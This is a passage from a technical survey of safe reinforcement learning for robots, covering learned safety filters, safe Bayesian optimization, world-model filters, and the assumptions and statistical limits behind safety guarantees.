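averaged over the state variables, and requires it to stay above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the variance between the networks can be at most a ninth of the noise variance. As the robot collects data, the networks agree over a larger region and the filter allows more.

UPSi also computes a region around the planned path that should contain every state the robot could reach. In one dimension, the radius r of this region grows according to

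r(n+1) = |F| r(n) + w_max + e(n)

where F is the factor by which the model multiplies a small deviation, w_max is the largest possible noise, and e(n) bounds the error from treating the model as linear. With several state variables, the regions are ellipsoids. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that they contain all reachable states if the networks don't underestimate the noise, their average error is negligible wherever the ratio is above its threshold, and the designer knows a bound on the noise and limits on how quickly the dynamics change. They tested this on a simulated pole on a cart, with a well-trained model and known constants, and all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted regions.

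The learning experiments used a simpler filter. It adds variances from step to step instead of worst-case errors, which makes the region narrower. It also drops the feedback rule that would limit the region's growth, and it checks the model's reliability only along the planned path. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these simplifications break the formal guarantees, so the filter's safety in these experiments is an empirical result.

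The experiments compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that also uses neural ensembles but has no constraint on the model's reliability. The tasks involved a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a drone with twelve state variables that had to climb without tilting more than 10 degrees. Over eight training runs per task, UPSi reduced violations during exploration on all three, most clearly on the cart-pole and the drone, and its policies earned about as much reward as policies trained without any filter.

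| Task | Steps without a plan, XMPSC | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Inputs that UPSi changed after training | Average solving time, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart-pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.3–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values across the training runs. A drone can't wait ten seconds for its next input, so this filter works only in simulation for now. Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow solving as a main limitation.

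The safety margins are also narrower than the name "predictive safety filter" suggests. The designers tuned the width of the margins separately for each task. On the cart-pole, the region that had to stay within the limits covered 95% of the predicted distribution, but for the drone it covered only 40%. Wider margins are safer as long as some plan satisfies them, but they leave the planner fewer plans to choose from.

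When the solver finds no plan, the robot continues with the last one it found. Once that plan runs out, the robot applies the policy's input unfiltered. On the cart-pole, this backup procedure started about a tenth as often as with XMPSC, which probably explains part of the improvement in safety.

### Learning the filter itself

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the slow planning problem by training a second neural network to act as the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, works in rounds:

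1. It fits an ensemble of networks to the data collected so far.
2. It trains the filter in simulated runs of this model.
3. It trains the task policy with the filter switched on, partly in the model and partly on the robot, and adds the robot's data to the dataset.

In each state, the filter network outputs a boundary that divides the possible inputs into permitted and forbidden ones. For the cart, which has one input, this would be a single limit, such as a push of at most 2.68 newtons. For a walking robot with six joints, it is a flat surface in six dimensions. If the policy chooses a forbidden input, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted point. This requires one network evaluation and a small optimization problem, so most of the computation happens beforehand, as with reachability. A single training run for the filter took 40 minutes for a cart-pole and about 7 hours for the MuJoCo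 Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on a large graphics processor.

The filter learns through reinforcement learning, with its own reward. It earns 1 point for each step in which the simulated robot neither fails nor leaves the region where the model is reliable. If either happens, the run ends with a penalty of 100 points. This reward alone would favor a filter that forbids nearly everything, so the training objective includes a term that discourages strict boundaries. When Eisele and colleagues removed that term in the cart-pole experiment, the filter still prevented failures well, but the policy earned less reward.

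The starting points of the simulated runs also had to be chosen carefully. Many runs start shortly before an earlier failure, when there is still time to prevent it. This matters for the Walker, which fails if its body rises above a height limit. Once it has jumped too hard, no movement in the air can prevent the violation, so the filter must act before the robot leaves the ground.

#### Failures and reward

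In ten training runs on a cart-pole that had to drive to a goal near the end of its track, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run. On both the cart-pole and the Walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO with a Lagrangian, an earlier method that learns a filter in a simulator, or an unprotected model-based learner. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart-pole and about as much as PPO with a Lagrangian on the Walker. The unprotected learner earned more on both tasks.

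The count leaves out the initial data. Dyna-SAuR needs 30,000 steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the Walker before it can train its first filter. Eisele and colleagues collected these steps without safety constraints, using stabilizing controllers whose inputs they disturbed with noise and replaced with random ones at every second step. They gave the other methods as many steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair, but on a real walking robot the falls in those 4 million steps would matter. Each later round added 40,000 steps, so the unprotected phase was as long as 100 rounds of filtered learning. Logged data from an existing robot could replace this phase if they covered a wide enough range of inputs.

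The learned filter has no formal guarantee either. Its safety depends on how well the training worked and how accurate the model is in the region it treats as reliable. Eisele and colleagues checked the model's accuracy on two slices of the cart-pole's state space. Every prediction they tested inside the region had an error below 0.01, and the region was smaller than it could have been. On the Walker, the region grew less and the reward stopped rising, which they take as a sign that the method explores inefficiently when there are many state variables.

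Both methods come from one institute at RWTH Aachen University, and the papers share two authors. Neither paper tests its method on hardware. Together they make a good case that a filter can work without equations of motion, but both filters lose the guarantee that was the main argument for using one.

### Should the policy train with the filter on?

A designer can train a policy in a simulator without the filter and add the filter only on the real robot, or use it during training too. If the robot learns on its own hardware, the filter has to be on from the start. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, the choice depends on how the policy and the filter interact.

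The filter makes the smallest change at each step, which doesn't necessarily minimize the loss over a whole run. Suppose a drone's policy has learned to fly straight to its goal, but the real room has a wide pillar in the way. As the drone approaches the pillar, the safe input closest to "forwards" is to slow down, and finally to hover, so the drone stays safe but never reaches the goal. A planner that included the pillar in the task would have routed the drone around it.

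The loss isn't always so large. A 2 kg cart whose policy always proposes a 4-newton push accelerates until it reaches the edge of Ω, then brakes along the edge and stops at the wall. This is close to the fastest way to get there, even though the policy contains no information about the wall.

Training with the filter on discourages such dead ends. A simulated drone that hovers in front of the pillar earns little reward, so the learning algorithm searches for a route around it. The filter also doesn't have to exclude the best policy. A policy that never violates the constraints, whatever the disturbance, stays inside the largest safe set, so a filter built on that set with no added caution would never correct it. A filter with a smaller set, a short horizon or a cautious α can exclude the best policy, and then the robot loses performance however long it trains.

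A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the filter reduces a proposed push of 3 newtons and one of 4 newtons to the same 2.68. The cart moves identically and the reward is the same, so training does not favour the smaller push. A common remedy is to subtract the size of the correction from the reward, which lowers the reward by 0.32 for the first proposal and 1.32 for the second. The policy then learns to propose inputs that need little correction. Eisele and colleagues use this penalty in Dyna-SAuR and credit it partly to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025), by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig.

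The program must also record both the input the policy proposed and the input the motors applied. The policy should learn from the proposed input, because that is what it can change, while the dynamics model should learn from the applied one. If the filter reduced a 4-newton push on a 1 kg cart to 2.68 newtons, but the model was trained on the 4-newton value, it would estimate the cart's mass as about 1.5 kg.

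A policy can safely depend on the filter as long as the filter always works. UPSi changed at least 81% of the drone's inputs after training, though Frauenknecht and colleagues note that many of these corrections may be tiny. But if UPSi goes too long without finding a plan, the robot uses the policy's unfiltered input, just when a policy that has relied on corrections is least trustworthy. A braking controller would be a safer last resort for the cart. The drone would need a backup controller that works from every state in which the planner might fail, and finding those states is again the problem of computing a safe set.

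## What if the constraints or the task are what is unknown?

A safety filter needs a definition of failure, which designers usually write down themselves, for example as a distance to a wall or a limit on a drone's tilt. Sometimes they can't, because they don't know how hard the cart can brake before a stack of boxes on it tips over, or because they can recognise a spill in a photograph but have no formula for it. The constraint c, the cost J or both must then be learned from data, and the designer needs other prior knowledge in their place, such as a safe starting point, expert demonstrations or labelled examples of failure.

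### A constraint that the robot can measure

Suppose the boxes are safe if they lean no more than 10 degrees, and a sensor measures the lean to within half a degree. The designer doesn't know how the lean depends on the braking force, but knows that 1 newton is safe and assumes that each extra newton adds at most 5 degrees. The tests take place far from the wall.

At 1 newton the sensor reads 3 degrees. The true lean is at most 3.5 degrees, which leaves 6.5 to spare, so the designer can safely add 1.3 newtons. At 2.3 newtons the sensor reads 6.9 degrees, so 2.82 newtons is safe to try, and the reading there shows that 3.03 is also safe. If the lean is really 3 degrees per newton, the tests approach 3.17 newtons but never reach the true limit of 3.33, because the designer has to allow for the sensor's error.

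The cart is safe only if the assumed rate is right. If the boxes begin to slide at 2 newtons and lean 8 degrees further for each newton after that, the same rule raises the force from 2.3 to 2.52 newtons, at which the boxes lean 10.2 degrees.

#### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 by Sui and colleagues, expands a safe region in this way while looking for the best setting inside it. This form of Bayesian optimization uses a Gaussian process (GP) to predict how untested settings will perform. An early application to drones, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), defined safety as a minimum level of performance. But a controller with high gains can follow its path closely and still overshoot or demand too much of the motors. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore separates safety from performance.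 Its algorithm learns a performance function f(a) and one or more safety functions g(a), where a is the controller's settings. A setting is safe if every g(a) is at least zero. Each run of the robot gives a noisy measurement of all these functions.

The designer supplies at least one safe setting to start from. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For every candidate setting, the GP gives a lower and an upper bound on f and on each g.
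2. The safe set consists of the starting settings and all candidates for which the lower bound on every g is at least zero.
3. Within the safe set, the program finds the settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound on f is at least as high as the best lower bound. It also finds the settings that could enlarge the safe set if their test went well.
4. The robot tests whichever of these settings has the widest bounds, and the program adds the result to its data.

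At first, the algorithm tests mostly near the edge of the safe set, where the bounds are usually widest. Later it alternates between enlarging the set and improving performance inside it.

As in the proofs for learned dynamics, f and g must be smooth in the sense of the chosen kernel, with a known bound B on their size. If the confidence bounds are wide enough for this B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every tested setting is safe. In the version that also uses a known limit on how fast the functions change, a finite number of tests is enough to come within a chosen tolerance of the best setting the algorithm can reach. A better setting may exist in a separate safe region, but SafeOpt can't cross the unsafe settings in between. A later algorithm, GoSafe, can explore beyond the first region.

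Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a position controller on a Parrot AR.Drone, which had to move 1 metre sideways. The initial gains were stable but performed poorly, and the search range included gains that would certainly crash the drone. After 30 experiments of five seconds each, the drone moved quickly and smoothly, and every pair of gains tested had met the safety threshold. In another experiment, with a nonlinear controller, the same search without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

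#### The constant that nobody knows

These drone experiments used bounds of two standard deviations instead of the wider ones in the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant width roughly limits the probability of failure in each test rather than across all tests. With Gaussian errors, thirty independent tests at the edge of the safe set would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation, although in practice many tests are well inside the set.

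In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations took a shortcut of this kind and so lost the theoretical guarantee. The correct width requires a value for B, which they argue engineers currently cannot derive from what they know about a machine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full paper behind their article, reports that too small a value easily leads to violations. Too large a value can make the safe set so small that the algorithm gets stuck.

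Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the rule from the example with the boxes. Safety depends only on limits on the rate of change and the measurement error, while the GP is used only to choose which safe settings to test. A designer can sometimes get the rate limit from physics or a detailed simulation. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), researchers have used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates B from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) does without B but allows violations at a chosen rate. LoSBO's assumption seems the easiest of these for an engineer to check, but the sliding boxes show that a plausible rate limit can still be wrong.

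#### From settings to places

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other because each test starts afresh, but a robot exploring a building has to travel between the places it wants to test. SafeMDP, a 2016 extension to Markov decision processes, models an unknown safety measurement, such as the slope of the floor, as a function of the robot's state. If the floor is nearly level where the robot stands, the GP may predict that the next square metre is safe too. The robot goes there only if it can travel there and back through safe states, much like the recall condition of Moldovan and Abbeel. Checking this requires a model of how the robot moves, so the dynamics must be known in advance even though the constraint is not. A later version, SafeExpOpt-MDP, learns the task's objective as a separate unknown function.

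### A learned safety layer

SafeOpt works best with a few settings, whereas a neural-network policy has thousands or more. Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 to leave the policy alone and learn how each input changes the constraint. Their safety layer uses the approximation

c(x(k+1)) ≈ c(x(k)) + s(x(k))ᵀ u(k)

where a neural network learns s, the sensitivity of the constraint to the input, from recorded steps. The robot must be able to measure c, but nobody has to write down its formula. The layer then replaces the policy's proposal with the closest input for which the predicted c is at most zero. With one constraint the answer is

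u = u_learn − s · max(0, (c + sᵀu_learn) / (sᵀs))

For example, a 1 kg cart with a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second is moving at 2.2, so c is −0.3. Pushing with 1 newton for a tenth of a second adds 0.1 metres per second, so s is 0.1. If the policy proposes 4 newtons, the predicted c is 0.1, and the layer reduces the push to 3 newtons.

The layer checks only one step ahead, so it can allow a step after which a crash into the wall is unavoidable.

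Brunke and colleagues tested the safety layer on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole without leaving its permitted stretch of track. They trained three variants of PPO, with ten random seeds and more than 9 hours of simulated data each: plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for coming close to the limit, and PPO with the safety layer. The penalty and the safety layer both matched plain PPO's final performance with far fewer violations. The safety layer had the fewest and didn't slow down learning, but it needed careful tuning of a slack variable that determines how early it reacts. It reduced violations without eliminating them, which is consistent with safety level I.

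### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes the robot can't measure a constraint, but an expert who knows the constraint can demonstrate the task. The demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so the robot has to infer what is forbidden from what the expert avoided. To infer this, it needs an assumption about what the expert was trying to achieve.

Suppose a person steers the cart across a warehouse floor and takes a detour, although a direct route over five squares would have been shorter. If the person wanted to arrive as soon as possible, at least one of the five squares must be forbidden. Each square may be forbidden or permitted, which gives 32 combinations, and the detour rules out only the one in which all five are permitted. The other 31 fit the demonstration equally well. Each square elsewhere that the person had no reason to cross doubles that number.

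More demonstrations help if they differ from the first. If another person drives over the first two squares, at least one of the remaining three must be forbidden, which leaves 7 combinations. Repeating the original detour a hundred times would rule out no further combinations.

An algorithm can prefer the combinations with the fewest forbidden squares, but it then has to guess among those. To be certain of avoiding the forbidden squares, the robot must treat every square that no expert has crossed as forbidden. It can then combine pieces of the demonstrated routes but cannot find a shorter route through other squares. A designer who knows that the obstacle is a single rectangle, or that it is at least two squares wide, can exclude many combinations without more demonstrations.

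The inference also depends on the cost function. If the driver took the detour because the floor was smoother there, no square needs to be forbidden.

#### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

The same ambiguity affects the task itself. Schoellig and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as a form of imitation learning that recovers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The method needs further assumptions, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. More realistic rewards can also be hard to tell apart. For the cart of unknown mass, braking 1 metre from the wall is the best policy whenever a crash is at least as bad as half a metre of unused space. An observer who sees an expert brake there can't tell whether a crash is as bad as half a metre of unused space or a thousand metres. The difference matters when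 the robot applies the reward elsewhere. If the robot could save 10 centimetres by taking a 1% risk of a crash, it would do so under the lower penalty, where the expected loss is only half a centimetre, but not under the higher one, where the expected loss is 10 metres.

### Failures in camera images

A designer can sometimes label examples of failure even when no sensor measures it directly. For example, a camera image shows whether a vase has fallen over, but the image has thousands of pixels, and no equation describes how pushing the vase changes them. A world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of a robot, that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers z, called the latent, and predicts how an action changes z.

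Latent safety filters apply reachability analysis to this model. A classifier l(z), trained on labelled examples, is negative in failures and positive elsewhere. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates V(z), the smallest future value of l if the robot acts as safely as possible. If a proposed action would lower V to a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over. The designer's prior knowledge now consists of labels and recordings, which must include failures.

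#### When the world model is wrong

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that disagreement within an ensemble can fail to reveal such errors. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still agreed in the slippery area, and the car hit an obstacle.

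At each step, their method measures the world model's error by comparing the latent the model predicted with the latent inferred from the new camera image. It uses past errors to choose a radius, then searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest V. If the predicted latent has a V of 0.5 but the lowest V within the radius is 0.1, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 intervenes.

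The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts an error bar as new errors come in. The target in these experiments was to cover 80% of errors. The program set each radius to cover a certain share of past errors. It raised that share by 4 percentage points whenever a new error exceeded the radius, and otherwise lowered it by 1 point. A cap on the radius kept the search away from meaningless latents.

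In the car simulation, the larger radius triggered an early intervention, and the car avoided the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With delayed images and similar disturbances, their filter succeeded more often than the others they tested. UNISafe, an earlier filter that treats ensemble disagreement as danger, had fewer failures but often stopped the arm before it finished.

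A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers trained the classifier and world model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed recorded actions in 480 runs and counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many good throws it left alone. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. The search roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still fast enough for the arm. Because the actions were recorded, these runs don't show how well a policy would continue after an intervention.

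Their theorem bounds how often the world model's error exceeds the radius. For a 100-step run with the tomato experiment's settings, the bound is 62% of the steps, and it holds with only 75% probability. Even when the error stays within the radius, the classifier or V could be wrong. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and reacts only after an error has appeared. The hardware results are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

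#### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

A filter can also fail by blocking safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) traces part of this problem to the latent. If the world model gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent, every filter that uses this latent must treat them alike.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing all ten. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that are in such mixed cells. They prove that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to stop every dangerous action in the data.

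Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal. A block stood at a random position, visible only in the camera images. One filter used the latent of an ordinary world model, and another used a world model also trained on the safety labels. The third had a separate encoder, a network that compressed the images for safety alone. The filters used a small classifier instead of cells. They set its threshold so that each filter would accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

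| | Ordinary world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other filters had even fewer wall collisions, because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

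Mootz and colleagues tested whether the latents held any information about the block by creating 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the one with the separate encoder distinguished 86%. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent, which it could do without retaining information about the block.

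The overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latents, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder, but their ranking didn't change. All the results come from one simulated maze and one world model. In the planning test, the separate encoder also used a different classifier from the other two, so the comparison of goals reached isn't exact.

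### Limits stated in words

People often give limits in words, such as "keep drinks away from the laptop". A language model could translate this into a rule about two objects, and a vision system could locate them. The result might be an ordinary constraint that a conventional filter can enforce, such as keeping a cup at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. The filter's proof covers only that constraint, so it offers no guarantee for a laptop the vision system fails to recognise or a tablet the speaker would also have wanted to protect.

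A designer can also allow the constraint to change while the robot is running. Mootz and colleagues cite AnySafe, a 2026 method that represents the constraint in the latent space so that a filter can adapt to a new one. The designer then doesn't need to train a filter for every rule, but the robot still needs a correct translation of what people mean into what the filter forbids.

### Can a learned definition of failure support a guarantee?

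A reachability proof shows that the robot avoids failure when the constraint is known, but when a classifier defines failure, it shows only that the robot avoids the states the classifier labels as failures. If the classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions and the safety filter stops 98% of the rest, 6.9% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 2% if the classifier missed none.

Designers can avoid this gap by calibrating the whole filter on real outcomes. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold using held-out actions that had led to a collision, regardless of what the classifier had predicted. They had trained the classifiers on earlier labels that omitted collisions during the action itself, but they used corrected labels for the calibration. The 2% limit holds even with a poor classifier, though the filter then rejects more safe actions.

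It is an average over dangerous actions like those in the calibration data. The filter on the ordinary world model met the limit overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The calibration actions were also random, so the 2% may not hold for a planner, which chooses its actions to reach a goal.

Calibration can't correct a mistake in what people decided to label as a failure. In the tomato experiment, a failure was a tomato that landed outside the bin. By that definition, a throw that hit a bystander before dropping into the bin would count as a success.

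## What do the guarantees rest on, and when do they fail?

Every guarantee described so far depends on something the designer assumed, such as a range of masses, a kernel or a safe starting policy. No algorithm can remove this dependence if the robot must be safe from its first step. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) states that without prior knowledge about the safety of the environment, it is impossible to guarantee safety for the first step or any later one. Vignola and colleagues call the problem "generally ill-posed" in that case.

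### Why safety from the first step needs a prior

Suppose a robot has recorded a million steps. For any combination of state and input that it hasn't tried, we can write down two versions of the dynamics f that agree with every record, one in which the combination is harmless and one in which it leads to a crash. No algorithm can tell from the records which version is true, so a guarantee would have to cover both and therefore forbid the combination.

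At the start the robot has no records, so every input is untested, including doing nothing. Later it can't rely on repeating only what has worked before, because when distances and speeds vary continuously, it almost never returns to exactly the same state. With random disturbances, even exact repetition isn't enough, because a hundred harmless outcomes don't rule out a 1% chance of a crash.

The argument fails if an assumption links the states the robot has visited to those it hasn't. In the cart's equation, the assumption is that the mass is the same at every speed. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the paper that introduced SafeMDP, assumes instead that the safety measurement changes gradually between neighbouring states.

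A safety guarantee can rest on incomplete knowledge. The designer doesn't know the cart's mass, but a correct range of 1 to 2 kg is enough to keep the cart safe on every run. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore goes too far when it claims that some violations during training are inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge.

### Can a robot do without one?

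One reply is to let the robot fail in a simulator. This works if the real robot behaves like the simulated ones, so the simulator's code again assumes a link between states. Training on simulated carts with random masses between 1 and 2 kg doesn't prepare a policy for a 3 kg cart. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model as the simulator. The model predicts what a robot's camera would see after an action and how likely a collision is. The designer then has to assume these predictions are right, including for collisions unlike any in the training data.

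Another approach is to accept some failures. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that a learner without a model can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. The designer must trade off how soon the learner finishes, how often it encounters unsafe events, and how many safe options it discards by mistake. The robot must also survive its failures and be able to try again, which Moldovan and Abbeel consider unrealistic for most physical systems. If the learner can't infer the safety of one state-action pair from another, it can identify an unsafe pair only by trying it, so 1,000 unsafe pairs could cause up to 1,000 crashes.

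A robot can also start from a safe policy, but that policy must be known to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes that the robot begins in a known safe set, which the program enlarges as data rule out possible dynamics. The paper compares this assumption to the safe starting points of other exploration methods and the terminal sets of MPC. Ten thousand runs of an old policy without a safety violation are good evidence that it is safe in the states it has visited. But the robot has to try different inputs to learn something new, and a single one can take it to a state the old policy has never visited. Whether the old policy can recover from there depends on the unknown dynamics.

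### A cart heavier than anyone assumed

The assumed link can also be false. Suppose the designer still believes that the cart weighs between 1 and 2 kg, but it weighs 3 kg. At 2 metres per second, the robust controller starts braking 1 metre from the wall, which is early enough for every cart in the assumed range. The 3 kg cart needs 1.5 metres and hits the wall at about 1.15 metres per second. The proof is still correct, because it covers only carts of up to 2 kg.

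A test push could have revealed the mistake. A force of 1 newton accelerates a 3 kg cart at 0.33 m/s². If the sensor reads 0.33 with an error of at most 0.1, the mass is between roughly 2.3 and 4.3 kg. This range doesn't overlap the assumed one, so the data contradict the prior. A program that removes every mass incompatible with the data, as in robust adaptive MPC, would eliminate all the masses it had assumed possible.

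The designer then knows that an assumption is false, but not which one. The sensor's error could be larger than its stated bound. A 2 kg cart with a wheel that drags with a force of a third of a newton would also give a reading of 0.33, and it could stop within a metre. A cautious designer would plan for the heaviest cart that is consistent with the push and start braking about 2.15 metres from the wall.

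A prior that is only slightly wrong can be harder to detect. If the cart weighs 2.2 kg and the sensor reads 0.45 m/s², the reading implies a mass of about 1.8 to 2.9 kg. This overlaps with the assumed range, so the program narrows its estimate to between 1.8 and 2 kg, which still excludes the true mass. The cart brakes 1 metre from the wall but needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. With a push of 4 newtons, a 2.2 kg cart would nearly always give a reading below 1.9 m/s², which would contradict the assumed range.

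### Which assumptions can a designer check?

A single measurement can disprove most of the assumptions in these proofs, but no number of measurements can prove them.

#### Disturbance bounds

Even a thousand recorded gusts below the assumed bound don't prove that it holds, because a later gust could be stronger, and a single one above the bound would disprove it. If the gusts come in random order, the chance that the next one exceeds all of 999 recorded gusts is at most 1 in 1,000. A designer can base a probabilistic guarantee on that, but not a hard one.

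Some hard bounds come from physics, such as the maximum force of a motor. But when w also includes model error, its size depends on what the robot does. For a linear model, Schoellig and colleagues construct a bound from the largest possible errors over all permitted states and inputs. The bound applies only while the robot stays within those states and inputs.

#### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change, so its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. The earlier assumption that the boxes on the cart lean at most 5 degrees further for each added newton is an example, with L equal to 5 degrees per newton.

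Recorded data show only the average slope between measured points. In Schoellig and colleagues' terrain example, the height of the ground at position p is 0.01 cos(18p). A designer who started at the top of a bump and measured the height every 0.349 units would measure only the tops of bumps and conclude that the ground was flat.

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is easier to bound. Each layer can stretch differences between its inputs by at most a computable factor, and for common activation functions, the product of these factors is an upper bound on the network's constant. This bound applies only to the model, so the real robot's dynamics may still change faster than the network's predictions.

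#### Kernels and norm bounds

Fiedler and colleagues doubt that engineers can derive the bound B that Gaussian process (GP) proofs need, but data can at least show that a value is too small.

For example, take the kernel used earlier for the error in the cart's brake, and ignore measurement noise. If the force at 2 metres per second is 0.3 newtons below nominal, B must be at least 0.6. If the force at 2.2 metres per second is also known, and is only 0.1 newtons below nominal, B must be at least 2.05, because a function that changes this quickly is large under this kernel. A designer who had assumed B = 1 would then know the assumption was false, but no further readings could establish that 2.05 is large enough.

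#### State measurements

A designer can often check a sensor with a second instrument. Suppose the cart's distance sensor always reads 10 centimetres too much. The error cancels whenever the program subtracts one reading from another, so the program still estimates speed and mass correctly. Even a million recordings from this sensor wouldn't reveal the error, but one measurement with a tape would. A 2 kg cart that starts braking when the sensor reads 1 metre is really 0.9 metres from the wall, and it hits the wall at about 0.63 metres per second.

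Cameras are harder to check. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. They also describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have been late. The failed grasp alone doesn't show which.

### Error bars around the wrong answer

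A false assumption can also make error bars misleading. In Schoellig and colleagues' terrain example, a model built from the wrong functions was overconfident about the stretch of ground without measurements. The error bars of a GP fitted to the same data correctly widened over this gap when its settings were well tuned, but could be too narrow with the wrong settings.

A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose the designer assumes that the ground is level, so the model has only one unknown, the ground's height. With measurement noise of 0.002, a hundred measurements spread evenly over the bumps reduce the standard deviation of the estimated height to 0.0002. But the real ground rises and falls by 0.01 around that height, fifty times as much. The standard deviation is calculated as if the ground were level, so more data reduce it without reducing the error caused by the bumps.

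Here the designer could notice the mistake by comparing individual measurements with the prediction, because they differ by far more than the noise. This check doesn't work if the model fits the measured ground well and is wrong only in the gap.

### What testing alone gives

A designer can also test the finished policy without any model of the robot. If it fails with probability q in each trial, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is

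(1 − q)ⁿ

For a failure rate of q = 1/1,000, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials drops below 5% at n = 2,995. After about 3,000 trials without a failure, the designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials in total. Claiming a rate below 1 in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, which is almost a year of continuous testing at ten seconds per trial.

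The trials have to resemble later use. Three thousand runs with the same 1 kg cart provide no evidence about a 3 kg cart, but runs with 3,000 carts picked at random from the warehouse would provide some. Testing at 2 metres per second doesn't cover an approach at 4 metres per second.

The policy also has to stay the same throughout testing. If the designer retrains it after trial 2,000, the count starts again, and if a robot updates its policy after every run, the count never gets beyond one. Testing therefore suits a finished policy much better than one that is still learning. Testing also can't protect the robot during the trials.

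### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin without assuming a kernel or a Gaussian distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to use it for robots. The designer records K prediction errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes number

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

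The next error is then at most this large with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose a model has predicted the cart's stopping distance in 99 runs, and the designer records how much further than predicted the cart rolled each time. For δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 6 centimetres, the cart should brake 6 centimetres earlier than the model's prediction implies. The next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, though the margin will then be large.

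The guarantee holds on average over the sets of errors the designer might have recorded. For 99.9% coverage, 999 errors are enough, and the margin is the largest of them. But there is a 37% chance that later errors will exceed this margin more often than 1 time in 1,000. Using the largest of 2,995 errors reduces that chance to 5%, but direct testing would need no more runs than this for the same confidence.

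#### When the robot changes its own data

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means the old and new errors would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it, but successive steps of one run generally don't, because each state depends on the one before. Designers can avoid this problem by using only the largest error from each run.

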